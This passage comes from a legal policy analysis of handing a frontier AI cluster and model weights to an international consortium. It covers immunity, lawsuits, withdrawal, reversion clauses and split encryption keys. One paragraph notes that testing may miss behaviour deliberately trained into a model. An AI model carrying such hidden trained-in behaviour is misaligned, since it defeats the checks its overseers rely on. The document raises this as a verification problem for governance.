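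A 2022 EU decision provides the legal basis for this type of consortium, and the European Commission creates each consortium by a further decision. Five existed by June 2026, according to the Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026). One of them, which works on language technology, became fully operational about eleven months after its creation. Another, which builds digital models of cities, took 21 months to appoint a director. EFAI's organizers hope to start work in the second quarter of 2027, which looks optimistic even though the Commission has promised to speed up approvals.

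By the end of March 2026, the Commission had transferred the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure, a working shared system for cross-border public services, to a third consortium, made up of eleven states. This is a modest precedent for handing software and its operation to an international body, because the Commission had always intended the system for common use and did not have to give up any secrets.

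EFAI's computing hours could come from machines that their host countries do not own. According to AMD, the planned supercomputer LUMI-AI will belong to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and six countries will host it. The EU and the host countries normally share the cost of such machines and the time on them. Axner (2026) gives a total budget of €567.8 million for the largest class, half of it from the EU. A host country could therefore offer EFAI its own share of the hours, but not the whole machine.

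A total number of hours also doesn't show how many chips will run at once. One hundred million GPU-hours a year could come from about 11,400 GPUs running without a break or from 100,000 GPUs running for six weeks. Only the second arrangement would suit a very large training run, because training one model needs many chips working together. The first would take more than a third of the 30,324 GPUs that Axner counted in EuroHPC's systems in January 2026. Libnanews notes that the launch documents don't specify which sites will supply the hours or how the states will split them. The documents also don't settle the licences for EFAI's results, including its model weights.

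### Terms for the chips and the computing time

ITER's terms suit the cluster that the AI company owned. Congress would authorize the contribution, a federal agency would maintain the machines, and title would pass to the international body once it had tested and accepted them. The machines could stay in the same building throughout.

The credit would need a different formula, though, because chips lose value quickly, while a magnet may be useful for decades. Suppose the states agree to credit a cluster at $10 billion, its value falls by 30% a year, and the United States delivers it two years late. It would then be worth $4.9 billion, but under ITER's fixed credits the partners would still have to count it as $10 billion. The states should instead set the value on the day of acceptance. They should also decide who pays for electricity, repairs and replacements afterwards, since transferring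 title doesn't settle that.

The European plan is the better model for computing time, though it is unfinished. The United States would keep title to the machines and promise a service. The promise should specify the type of chip, how many the body can use at once, and what happens if a power failure or a military emergency interrupts a training run. The American agency could then owe replacement hours, for example, or their price in cash. Promising a service is also the only workable approach for the leased cloud capacity, since the government doesn't own those machines.

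Congress still has a role if the government keeps title to the equipment. Under *Gratiot*, a lease can count as a disposal of federal property, so an exclusive ten-year right to particular machines would probably need a statute. A promise of computing hours that the agency can supply from any suitable machine looks more like a service than a disposal of property. In either case, the agency has to pay for electricity and staff, and Congress could cut that funding as sharply as it cut funding for ITER in 2008.

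### Why the terms don't work for weights

The partners could not easily agree on how much credit the United States should get for contributing a model. ITER bases its credits on what a component should cost to make, but another copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. In the earlier hypothetical, though, sharing a copy cut the company's value by $120 billion. The partners would consider a credit based on that loss far too high, while Congress would object that one based on the cost of copying was far too low.

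The partners would also find it harder to check a model before accepting it. Engineers can test a magnet by running 40,000 amperes through it, but testing a model on thousands of tasks can still miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, including behaviour that somebody trained into it on purpose. The partners would have to trust the American developers or repeat much of the safety work themselves.

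ITER's licences are closest to what the states would need, because a fusion company can license background technology to the project without selling it. But a licence can't make leaked technology secret again. Intelsat's free access to technical data would spread copies further, and CERN's duty to publish would end the secrecy altogether.

The United States could avoid the problem by contributing only chips and computing time, and letting the body train its own model from scratch. That would take far more computing time than the Europeans have discussed. If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for a chip of the 2022 generation, 100 million GPU-hours a year gives about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. The body would then need nearly seven years to train one model at the 10^27 threshold in Forethought's plan.

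## Would national courts keep any power over the transferred assets?

If the United States handed over the cluster and the weights, American law would still apply to the international body, but American courts and police might be unable to enforce it. International organizations usually have immunity, which protects them from lawsuits and their property from searches. Under current law, an American court could hear some claims about the body's business in the United States. The court would have much less power over the body's machines and files, and the AI company's former shareholders would almost certainly fail to get the weights back.

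### Where the immunity comes from

Immunity keeps a member state from using its own courts to control an international organization. Without it, a judge in Virginia could freeze a training run that nine member countries had approved. Immunity can come from the founding treaty, from an agreement with the country that hosts the organization's headquarters, or from a national statute. The United Nations' 1947 headquarters agreement, for example, generally leaves American law in force inside the New York headquarters, but American officials may not enter to perform official duties without the Secretary-General's consent.

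The general American statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, covers an organization only if the United States takes part in it under a treaty or an Act of Congress, and normally only after the President has designated it by executive order. Congress sometimes makes the designation itself. The U.S. Code's *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations* lists the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as one example. If a President founded the AI body on his own authority, it would not qualify unless Congress at least voted money for American participation.

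The Act gives three kinds of protection, all in the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*:

| Protection | What it prevents | Limits in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | Lawsuits and court orders against the organization | The same as for foreign governments; the organization can waive it |
| Immunity of property | Searches and confiscation, wherever the property is and whoever holds it | The organization can waive the protection from searches |
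| Inviolability of archives | Officials seizing or reading the organization's records | None listed |

The Act does not define archives, so it is unclear whether model weights count. The main treaty on consulates defines consular archives to include tapes, registers and codes as well as papers, which suggests the storage medium doesn't matter. But archives are normally records of what an organization has done, and weights are more like a machine it uses. A court might well treat the training logs and safety test results as archives and the weights as ordinary property.

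The weights would be immune from search either way, so the distinction would matter mainly if a President or a treaty granted one protection without the other. It would also be wise to settle what happens to copies. In a case about the International Tin Council, Britain's highest court held that a document lost its protection as part of the archives once an authorized official had given it to an outsider. By the same reasoning, the body could not claim inviolability for a copy of the weights it had licensed to a company.

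### When someone can sue an organization

Until 2019, courts in Washington treated international organizations as almost completely immune from suit. That changed with a lawsuit over a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for the plant on condition that the operator protect local people and their environment. According to *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a case note in the American Journal of International Law, the IFC's own ombudsman found that the operator had broken the conditions and that the IFC had supervised it badly. Because the IFC was immune in India, local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington, where it is based.

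The 1945 Act gives international organizations "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity covered nearly all suits. Since 1952 the United States has protected foreign governments' sovereign acts but not their commercial ones, and Congress wrote that distinction into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) of 1976. The IFC claimed the older, broader immunity, but the Supreme Court ruled against it by seven votes to one. Chief Justice Roberts held that Congress had linked the two kinds of immunity so that they would change together. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought Congress had wanted to attract organizations to the United States, and worried that some organizations' core work might count as commercial.

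The farmers and fishermen still lost. The FSIA's commercial activity exception allows a suit "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, an act there connected with commercial activity elsewhere, or an act abroad that is connected with commercial activity abroad and has a direct effect in the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit found that the core of the complaint was in India, where the power station had done the damage. The IFC had decided in Washington to pay out the loan, but the payment was not wrongful apart from what happened in India.

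The following year the same court let a claim go ahead in *Matos Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022). Cuban doctors alleged that Cuba had forced them to work in Brazil, and that the health organization had passed Brazil's payments to Cuba through a bank account in Washington, keeping 5%. Knowingly profiting from forced labour is an offence in its own right, so the claim was mainly about what the organization did in Washington. The court decided only that the allegations were sufficient if true. In August 2026 it refused to let the organization appeal immediately against an order to produce evidence about its immunity. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Jurisdictional Discovery in FSIA Cases Not Immediately Appealable* (2026), the judges noted that nearly eight years had passed without a final answer on immunity.

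A claimant against the AI body would therefore need to identify something it did wrong in the United States. A decision made at an American headquarters would not be enough if the harm and the wrongful conduct were abroad.

### Former shareholders who want the weights back

The shareholders' claim for compensation would be against the United States. A suit for the weights themselves would ordinarily have to come from the company, which owned them. Its most obvious argument is the FSIA's expropriation exception, which covers "rights in property taken in violation of international law". The exception also requires the property, or something exchanged for it, to have a connection with commercial activity in the United States.

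The Supreme Court interpreted the exception narrowly in *Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp* (2021). The heirs of Jewish art dealers had sued Germany over a collection of medieval relics, which they said the Nazi government had forced the dealers to sell in 1935. They argued that the sale was an act of genocide and so violated international law. The justices unanimously held that the exception refers only to the international law of expropriation, which treats a state's taking of its own nationals' property as a domestic matter.

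That rule defeats most of the company's case, because the American government took an American company's property. It makes no difference that an international body now has it. A foreign investor might try to avoid the rule. When Venezuela seized a drilling company's oil rigs, the D.C. Circuit held that the American parent company could sue but its Venezuelan subsidiary could not. A Japanese firm that owned the whole AI company could cite that ruling, but it would help a pension fund with 2% of the shares much less. Both would also have to show that the taking violated international law, which is difficult if the Treasury pays fair compensation.

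The connection with American commerce can also be hard to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act’s Expropriation Exception* (2025) discusses *Hungary v. Simon*, in which Holocaust survivors sought compensation for seized property. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that merely alleging that Hungary had sold the property and mixed the proceeds with its other money did not establish the connection. The AI company could face the same problem if the body sold copies of the weights and put the income into its general budget.

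The company could instead invoke the commercial activity exception, arguing that each sale of access to the model is a new theft of its trade secret. But in *Rong v. Liaoning Provincial Government* (2006), the D.C. Circuit refused to treat a seizure as commercial merely because the new owner later used the property in business. And if the original taking was lawful, the body owns the weights, so selling access to the model isn't theft.

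The U.S. Code contains a less obvious exception, for disputes over property in the United States "acquired by succession or gift". The company could argue that the cluster and the American copy of the weights were gifts to the body. Congress was probably thinking of inheritances, and the government could answer that it received shares and votes in return. The argument is unlikely to succeed, though nobody seems to have tried it on facts like these.

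Suing someone else who holds a copy of the weights might also fail. In *Republic of the Philippines v. Pimentel* (2008), victims of Ferdinand Marcos's regime claimed about $35 million from an account he had set up with an American broker. The Philippines said the money belonged to it, but it was immune from suit and refused to take part. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because continuing without the Philippines would be unfair to it. A suit against a cloud provider over who owns the weights could be dismissed for the same reason.

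The company's best chance is therefore to challenge the seizure before the transfer, while a court can still order American officials not to hand over the weights.

### A person harmed by a released model

Suppose the body sells a medical model to American hospitals, and the model recommends a dose that injures a patient in Ohio. The patient could probably sue the body, because the sale was commercial and both the sale and the injury happened in the United States. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. Private firms also sell software to hospitals, so the sale would be commercial even if the nine states only wanted to improve public health.

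Her position would be weaker if the body had published the weights free of charge and a criminal had used them to attack the hospital's computers. Giving software away is less clearly commercial, and after *Jam* a court would also consider what the criminal did. She could turn to a separate exception for injuries and property damage in the United States, which the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (2018), a guide for judges, lists under "noncommercial torts". That exception has two serious limits:

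- It excludes "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve a judgment about policy. A vote by six of the nine founders to release a model is a very good example of one. A technician's failure to run a compulsory safety test is not.
- The D.C. Circuit requires the whole wrong to take place in the United States. In 2017 it dismissed a suit by a man in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware, because the people who planned and sent it were abroad. A model released from a data centre in the Netherlands would raise the same objection.

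A patient in Poland would be worse off, since the events at the core of her complaint would probably have happened in Poland. Even if an exception applied, an American judge could dismiss the case because a court elsewhere was better placed to hear it.

The Ohio patient could also sue the hospital, or a company that had adapted the model for it, since neither has immunity as an international organization. She could not sue the body's engineers or board members for what they did in their official roles, because the 1945 Act protects them too. If she won against the body, she might have trouble collecting. The FSIA lets courts seize some commercial property to pay a judgment, but the 1945 Act protects an organization's property from "confiscation", and it is unclear whether that prevents such seizures.

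### An agency with a search warrant

Suppose the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suspects an engineer at the body's data centre in Virginia of sending the weights to a hostile government. It gets a warrant, but the 1945 Act makes the body's property immune from search. *Jam* would not help the FBI, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the Act's paragraph on lawsuits, which refers to the immunity of foreign governments. The paragraph on searches contains no such reference, which strongly suggests that the commercial activity exception does not apply to it.

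When the body leases computing capacity, the cloud provider's building and machines have no immunity of their own, but the Act protects the body's property "by whomsoever held". Agents might therefore be free to enter the building but have no right to read the body's files.

Without entering the body's premises, the FBI could search the engineer's home and arrest him, because stealing the weights is not part of his official duties. The Secretary of State can require a foreign employee to leave the country. The FBI could also ask the body to waive its immunity. If waivers count as ordinary decisions, the United States could grant one by itself with its 52% of the votes. Partners who want protection from the American government should therefore make waivers a major decision.

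The President could also lift the AI body's immunities himself, because the 1945 Act lets him withhold, withdraw, condition or limit an organization's immunities in light of its functions, or revoke its designation altogether. In 1983, for example, President Reagan gave Interpol, the international police organization, immunity from suit but withheld the protections for its property and archives, which President Obama added in 2009. A President could withdraw those protections from the AI body and send agents into its data centre the same day, although this might breach the founding agreement.

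### If the founding treaty grants absolute immunity

The founders could prevent this by writing a stronger immunity into the treaty. In *Jam*, the Supreme Court described the 1945 Act as a set of default rules that an organization's charter can change. The UN has "immunity from every form of legal process" unless it waives it, and the International Monetary Fund has a similar clause, according to Project Finance's *Development banks*.

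Perkins and Pei (2019) warn in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* that a clause of this kind may need legislation before it binds American courts. The Cuban doctors' case supports this warning. The health organization relied on the constitution of the World Health Organization, which provides for whatever immunities are "necessary" and leaves a later agreement to define them. The D.C. Circuit held that this provision was too vague for a judge to apply and that the United States had never ratified the later agreement. The AI treaty should therefore state the immunity exactly, and Congress should enact it, as it did for the International Monetary Fund.

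With that done, neither the company nor the patient could sue the body without its consent. The company would still have its compensation claim against the United States, and the patient could still sue the hospital. The FBI would still be unable to search the data centre. If the treaty and statute protected property as well, the President could no longer let the FBI in by executive order, though Congress still could by passing a later statute.

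Absolute immunity can leave injured people without compensation. In 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti after UN peacekeepers' sewage contaminated a river, and it killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, pointing out that the UN's immunity treaty requires it to provide a way to settle private claims and that it had provided none for them. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2016 because the treaty did not make immunity depend on meeting that requirement.

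Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom must also consider a limit set by the European Convention on Human Rights, to which those three founders belong. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two British men had worked for years through outside firms at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt. When the agency ended the arrangement, they claimed that German law had made them employees of the agency. The German courts held that the agency was immune, and the men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this denied them access to a court.

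The European Court ruled against them, but it said a "material factor" was whether they had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. They could have gone to the agency's own appeals board and possibly sued the firms that had employed them. But in 2013 the court accepted the UN's immunity from a suit by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no alternative forum against the UN, partly because the case concerned a military mission under the Security Council. An organization that sells or releases AI models could not easily claim the same treatment.

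The founders could satisfy the European test by setting up an independent tribunal to hear claims against the body, including claims from people who never had a contract with it. The patient in Ohio could use the tribunal too, although no American rule requires one. The tribunal would need its own fund to pay awards, because national courts could not seize the body's chips if the board refused.

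## Could the state get its assets back?

The United States could leave the international body fairly easily. Getting the cluster back would be harder, because that depends on who holds title to it and where it is. Stopping the other eight states from using the model would be harder still, and probably impossible once one of them had a working copy.

### Who can take the United States out

The Constitution sets out how the country enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In December 1978 President Carter recognized the government in Beijing and gave notice that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other senators persuaded a district judge to stop him, on the ground that the Senate had traditionally taken part in ending treaties (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Goldwater v. Carter*). An appeals court reversed that ruling. In 1979 the Supreme Court, by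 six votes to three and without hearing argument, ordered *Goldwater v. Carter* dismissed. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question. Justice Powell disagreed with them, but thought the senators had sued too early because Congress and the President had not reached a deadlock.

Presidents have since acted as if the Supreme Court had ruled in their favour. George W. Bush left a missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, and a federal judge relied on *Goldwater* to dismiss a challenge by members of Congress. President Trump left two more arms control treaties in 2019 and 2020. Practice therefore strongly favours the President, but, as Wachtel points out, there is almost no controlling precedent on whether he has the power.

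The answer might change if Congress forbade withdrawal in advance. In December 2023 it barred the President from leaving NATO unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an Act. Broeg argues in *Leaving the Twilight Zone* that such a law is valid. Under *Youngstown*, the President's power is weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed will, as he would by defying such a law, and Broeg thinks a court could decide the case. The Justice Department is likely to disagree. In 2020 its Office of Legal Counsel advised that Congress could not even make the President wait 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights.

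The eight partners should ask for a clause like the NATO one, but they shouldn't rely on it. The implementing statute protects them better, because it would remain law even if a President withdrew the United States from the organization. The training limit, for example, would bind American companies until Congress changed it, unless the statute tied the limit to membership.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

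On 20 January 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. The government stopped funding the organization, recalled its own staff and declared the withdrawal complete a year later, in the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026).

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but Congress reserved a right to leave when it approved membership by joint resolution in 1948. The United States had to give a year's notice and first pay what it owed for the organization's current fiscal year. According to Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, it owed $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025. DW put the debt lower, at just over $130 million, and reported that it was disputed. The WHO also thought that "current fiscal year" might cover some or all of the 2026 dues, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially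 exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*. In its reply, the WHO treated the American announcement as a "notification of withdrawal" that raised issues for its Executive Board (WHO, 2026).

In practice, the United States left the WHO without paying what it owed. An American law made payment a condition of leaving, so the President was arguably disobeying Congress as well as the WHO, but the WHO had no obvious way to make him pay. An AI body that wanted departing members to settle their debts would need to hold a deposit from every member.

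On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered a much larger withdrawal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 66 organizations, 31 of them in the United Nations. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ranges from the International Cotton Advisory Committee to the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992. The President cited only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his legal authority. For UN entities that have no members, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, the order defines withdrawal as ending American participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* adds the Paris climate agreement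 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which the United States was leaving for the third time.

None of these organizations seems to have held an American asset as valuable as a frontier model, so the withdrawals don't show how a government would recover one. They do show the eight partners how quickly a President can leave. A country can also lose benefits by leaving, even when it has little property to recover. DW reported that American officials were still working out what to do about lost access to other countries' health data. If the United States left the AI body, it could similarly lose access to every model the body trained afterwards.

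### What a departing member gets back

| Organization | When a member may leave | What it gets back | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | After the agreement's first ten years; the host, Euratom, may not leave | No equipment or money, though its licences continue | Its share of construction, and of decommissioning if it leaves during operation |
| CERN | Since the Convention's seventh year, subject to minimum periods for particular programmes | Nothing | Contributions until the end of the financial year after notice |
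| IAEA | Since the Statute's fifth year, or on refusing an amendment | Nothing for leaving | That year's budget, and its contracts for Agency projects |
| Intelsat, before privatization | On three months' notice | Money for its investment share | Its share of commitments made before notice |

ITER's terms are the strictest. Under its founding agreement, a state that leaves must still pay its full share of the reactor's construction costs. When experiments end, the remaining equipment goes to France for decommissioning, so the United States would not get its magnets back. The research licences that members grant each other are irrevocable and continue after a member leaves or the project ends.

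A state that has left CERN has no claim to its assets, even if the organization later closes. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) divides any surplus among the states that are members at that point, in proportion to what they have paid, and requires them to cover any deficit. A state that expected the organization to collapse would have to choose between staying for a share of the assets and leaving early to avoid the debts.

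The IAEA Statute has no rule for dissolving the Agency, and leaving the Agency does not by itself give a member the right to take back material it supplied. A member that supplies uranium can't require the Agency to store it separately, so there may be no identifiable material to return. The Agency must agree to reimburse members for what they supply, unless the two sides arrange otherwise.

Intelsat treated members more like investors. Under its operating agreement, reproduced by CyLaw, each investor's financial interest equalled its percentage share of the organization's valuation. When Taiwan's government withdrew, it had a claim to money but not to a satellite. It gave notice in September 1976 and had left by December, according to United Nations treaty records.

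That rule would be expensive for the AI body. In the earlier invented example, the body's assets were worth $260 billion and the American share about $135 billion. If the United States left, the other members would have to raise $135 billion to keep the project going, probably by selling access to the model. They would insist on paying over many years, or on ITER's rule that a departing member gets nothing.

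Intelsat's later history shows the risk of adding safeguards late. In 2001 the member states transferred most of its assets to a private company. A small treaty organization, ITSO, remained to protect the public interest and kept some funds and customer contracts, according to a filing reproduced by FCC.report (2006). The company also used orbital positions and radio frequencies that the member states regarded as their common heritage. The member states later amended the treaty to protect the rights to these positions and frequencies if the company gave them up, misused them or went bankrupt. According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026), several positions had already been lost. In the latest case, the national authority responsible for registering the position asked for it to be cancelled four days before the amendment took effect.

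### Euratom's uranium and Brexit

Euratom, the European nuclear community, is the best example of an international body formally owning a strategic material while its members use it. Its founders signed the treaty in 1957, when American law also reserved ownership of such material to the federal government. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. This applies to all such material that a member state or company produces or imports, provided it is subject to Euratom's safeguards. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, safety rules and the Community's option to buy.

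Ownership here means much less than it usually does. A power company can use up the Community's uranium without asking permission each time. The Community keeps an account of the material's value, but the holder takes any gain or loss. The Community's title mainly gives it a legal basis for supervising the material and controlling its supply.

Title became a practical problem when the United Kingdom left. As *BREXATOM* (2019) recounts, the British government gave notice of leaving Euratom under Article 50, the same exit clause it used for the European Union. The Euratom treaty did not specify who would own the material in Britain afterwards, so the two sides had to negotiate an answer. They put it in Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*:

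1. At the end of 2020, the Community's ownership of the material in the United Kingdom ended.
2. Title passed to the people or companies that already had the unlimited right to use it.
3. If the user was an EU member state or a company based in one, the Community kept important rights. It could require the user to deposit the material in a store under European supervision, and it could arrange its supply to buyers in Britain or elsewhere. Exports still needed approval from the user's own government.

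If a German utility had plutonium in a British store, the utility became its owner, but the Community could still exercise an owner's powers over it, even though the plutonium was now outside the Community. Britain also bought the Community's inspection equipment in Britain, at its value in the 2020 accounts, and promised to run its own equally effective safeguards system.

The AI body could divide rights in a similar way. It would own the model, and each founder would have an unlimited right to run a copy, subject to inspection and the rules on release. If the United States left, it would take title to its copy, while the body kept its rights over copies that German or Japanese companies were running on American servers. This would settle ownership, and the United States would not lose the model its company had built. But Britain already had the uranium and nobody else could use it, whereas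 the United States would own one copy of a model that eight other states could still run.

### Terms that would keep a way back

| Term | What it secures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loan of the cluster | The United States keeps title and gets the chips back when the loan ends | Old chips are worth little |
| Reversion clause | Title returns if a stated event occurs | Somebody must establish that it has occurred |
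| Licence ending on withdrawal | The body loses its legal right to run the model | It could go on running it |
| Hardware on American soil | The government can physically reach the machines | Partners can do the same with theirs |
| Split keys | No single state can open the stored weights | Anyone running the model must first decrypt it |

A loan is the simplest choice for the cluster, though it would protect access to the site and its power supply more than the chips' value. If a $10 billion cluster lost 30% of its value each year, as assumed earlier, it would be worth about $1.7 billion after five years.

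With a reversion clause, the body owns the asset until a specified event, such as a transfer to a non-member, returns title to the state. Congress has long put such conditions in grants of land, and the cases show that it must write them carefully. In *Schulenberg v. Harriman* (1874), Congress had granted land to Wisconsin for a railway, on condition that unsold land would revert if the line was not finished within ten years. The line was not finished, but the Supreme Court held that Wisconsin still had title because the United States had not reclaimed the land through a court or an Act of Congress. In *Marvin M. Brandt Revocable Trust v. United States* (2014), the government claimed an abandoned railway route across land in Wyoming, but lost because it had transferred the land decades earlier without reserving any interest in the route.

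A clause for the AI body should therefore list the events that trigger a return of the assets and specify whether title returns automatically. It should also name a tribunal to settle disputes, since the body's immunity might keep an American court from hearing the case. If the President alone decided whether one of those events had occurred, the partners would have something closer to a loan that he could cancel.

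A licence suits the weights better than a loan, because the United States can keep its own copy and sell or license other copies. The licence should also cover models that the body makes from the original. Otherwise the body could adapt the weights slightly, return the original file and keep using the adapted version. The partners would probably ask for ITER's rule that licences survive withdrawal. As a compromise, the United States could let them keep the version they had on the day it left, without any right to later American models.

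Split keys offer a technical safeguard as well as a legal one. A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides an encryption key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing. If each of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal held one piece and six were needed to rebuild the key, the eight that remained after an American exit could still open the file, and the United States could not. The founders could instead require the American piece every time, but then the project would stop whenever the United States left, which would give that country a veto far stronger than its votes.

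However, splitting the key protects the weights only in storage. Chips normally need the decrypted weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them. Some chips can keep data encrypted outside a protected area of the processor, which makes copying harder, but the states would have to trust the chipmaker and assume that no intelligence agency had found a way around the protection.

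### Why returning the file is not enough

A party that returns a file can keep copies of it. A model with a trillion numerical weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe the machines on an agreed list, but they could not prove that no other machine held the weights. The body might also have used the model's answers to train a smaller model, and its engineers would remember much of how the system worked.

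The commercial damage to the United States from leftover copies may be temporary, even though copying can't be reversed. If American companies keep improving their models, a copy from the day of withdrawal could be well behind within a year. The security risk lasts longer, because a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software is dangerous until somebody fixes the flaws, even if better models exist.

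A right to reclaim the assets would also weaken the commitment that makes the partners willing to join. If the United States can threaten to leave and take the cluster with it, some partners may vote for a release they think unsafe. Their power to block major decisions would then protect them much less than it appears to. They might respond by contributing less or demanding that more of the data centres be outside the United States.

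The founders could limit that threat by barring early withdrawal. ITER's members could not leave for ten years, by which time they had committed most of their equipment. Ten years is a very long time in AI, though, and Congress might refuse to commit for that long. The founders could instead allow earlier withdrawal but let the United States reclaim assets only if a tribunal found that the body had broken a specified rule, such as the ban on giving the weights to outsiders.

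The founders also need a rule for closing the organization, since Forethought intends its arrangement to be temporary. CERN can divide leftover money in proportion to contributions, but nobody can usefully divide a model, so each founder would get either a whole copy or nothing. Giving all nine a copy would create nine independent owners of a dangerous system, while destroying the model would require them to trust each other to delete it. The founders could agree on a rule much more easily before anyone knew what the model could do.

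### If the United States simply took the machines

Suppose the partners block a release, and Congress passes a law ordering federal marshals to seize the half of the body's data centres in the United States. The later statute would override the treaty in American courts, and it could also remove the immunity of the body's property.

The body might still be entitled to compensation. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), a Russian company sued over contracts for two ships that the government had requisitioned during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects the property of friendly foreigners. The amendment refers to "private property", but in *United States v. 50 Acres of Land* (1984) the Court applied it to land owned by a Texas city. A court could extend that reasoning to an organization of states, though none seems to have decided the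 question.

A President acting without a new statute would have trouble taking title, for the same reasons that defeated Truman. He might instead declare an emergency over a foreign threat and freeze the cluster under IEEPA, the sanctions law. The Act requires a foreign interest in the property, and the eight partners' stake in the body might qualify. A freeze would leave ownership unchanged but could stop the body from using the machines for years. The founding statute could prevent this by exempting the body from the Act.

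American law would be no defence under international law. Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in 1922, in breach of a treaty with Germany. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which preceded the ICJ, held in 1928 that a state must undo all the consequences of such an act as far as possible, by returning the property or paying its value. By that standard, the United States would have to give the machines back, or pay for them and for the interrupted work.

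If the state took its assets back, its partners would need a court with jurisdiction over the dispute. The IAEA and CERN agreements send unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) unless the parties choose another method. ITER's members promise only to consult and mediate, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the AI agreement would need its own clause giving the court jurisdiction. Even then, American courts would not enforce the ICJ's judgment without legislation.

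Practical measures would protect the partners better than legal ones. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, most of it in Europe, where Russia could not recover it. The partners would have similar power over the other half of the body's data centres. The Netherlands could also restrict sales by ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. If the founders had installed the kill switches that Forethought suggests, someone in another capital could shut the cluster down before the marshals took control of it.

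## Do other constitutions make such a transfer easier?

Several constitutions have clauses that make it easier to share decisions with an international body, but these clauses rarely cover gifts of property. The US Constitution has no such clause, so American lawyers argue about how much power Congress may delegate abroad. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway have one. The United Kingdom doesn't need one, because Parliament can pass any law. Ireland has no general clause and may need a referendum.

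| State | Votes needed to transfer powers | Court review |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary law, or two thirds of both chambers for many transfers tied to the EU | Constitutional Court |
| Netherlands | Majority, or two thirds of votes cast if the treaty conflicts with the constitution | None under the constitution |
| Denmark | Five sixths of all members, or a majority and a referendum | Ordinary courts |
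| Norway | Three quarters, or a majority if the transfer is of limited significance | Ordinary courts, with some deference |
| United Kingdom | Ordinary statute | Courts cannot strike down a statute |
| Ireland | Referendum if the constitution has to change | Ordinary courts |

### Powers and property

Under Article 24 of its constitution, the Basic Law, Germany "may by a law transfer sovereign powers to international organisations" (English text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection). Sovereign powers are those a state uses over people whether or not they agree, such as making rules, collecting fines and judging disputes. They do not include data centres or files of model weights.

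In the test case, these clauses therefore matter mainly for the limit on training runs, because the international body could use it to stop a company that never agreed to obey. They matter much less for the body's choices about its own models, because it makes those as the models' owner. They don't cover the gift of the weights and the cluster. This is an inference from the clauses' wording, since no court seems to have applied one to an AI project.

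Gifts of state property usually depend on ordinary budget law. Germany's Federal Budget Code generally lets the government dispose of assets only if it no longer needs them, and only for their full value. The annual budget can allow a lower price, and so can the finance ministry if there is an urgent federal interest. Norway's constitution has a separate article under which the government manages state property as parliament decides.

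The British government can give property away without a statute. By convention, a department that wants to make a gift worth more than £300,000 sends the House of Commons a written notice and waits 14 sitting days so that members can object. Britain has given military equipment to other countries this way. Giving away an AI company worth $260 billion, as in the earlier invented example, would be an unusual use of this procedure, but no rule like the American Property Clause forbids it. The statute that took the company could forbid it, however.

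### Germany and the patent court

Article 24 of Germany's Basic Law requires only an ordinary law, even for serious matters. In 1984 the Constitutional Court considered Germany's consent to the stationing of American nuclear missiles. The US President would decide whether to use them. The court treated the consent as a transfer of powers within NATO and held that the laws approving the alliance's treaties already covered it.

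In 1992 Germany added a stricter rule, Article 23, for European integration. A transfer under Article 23 needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. A transfer that changes the constitution in substance needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

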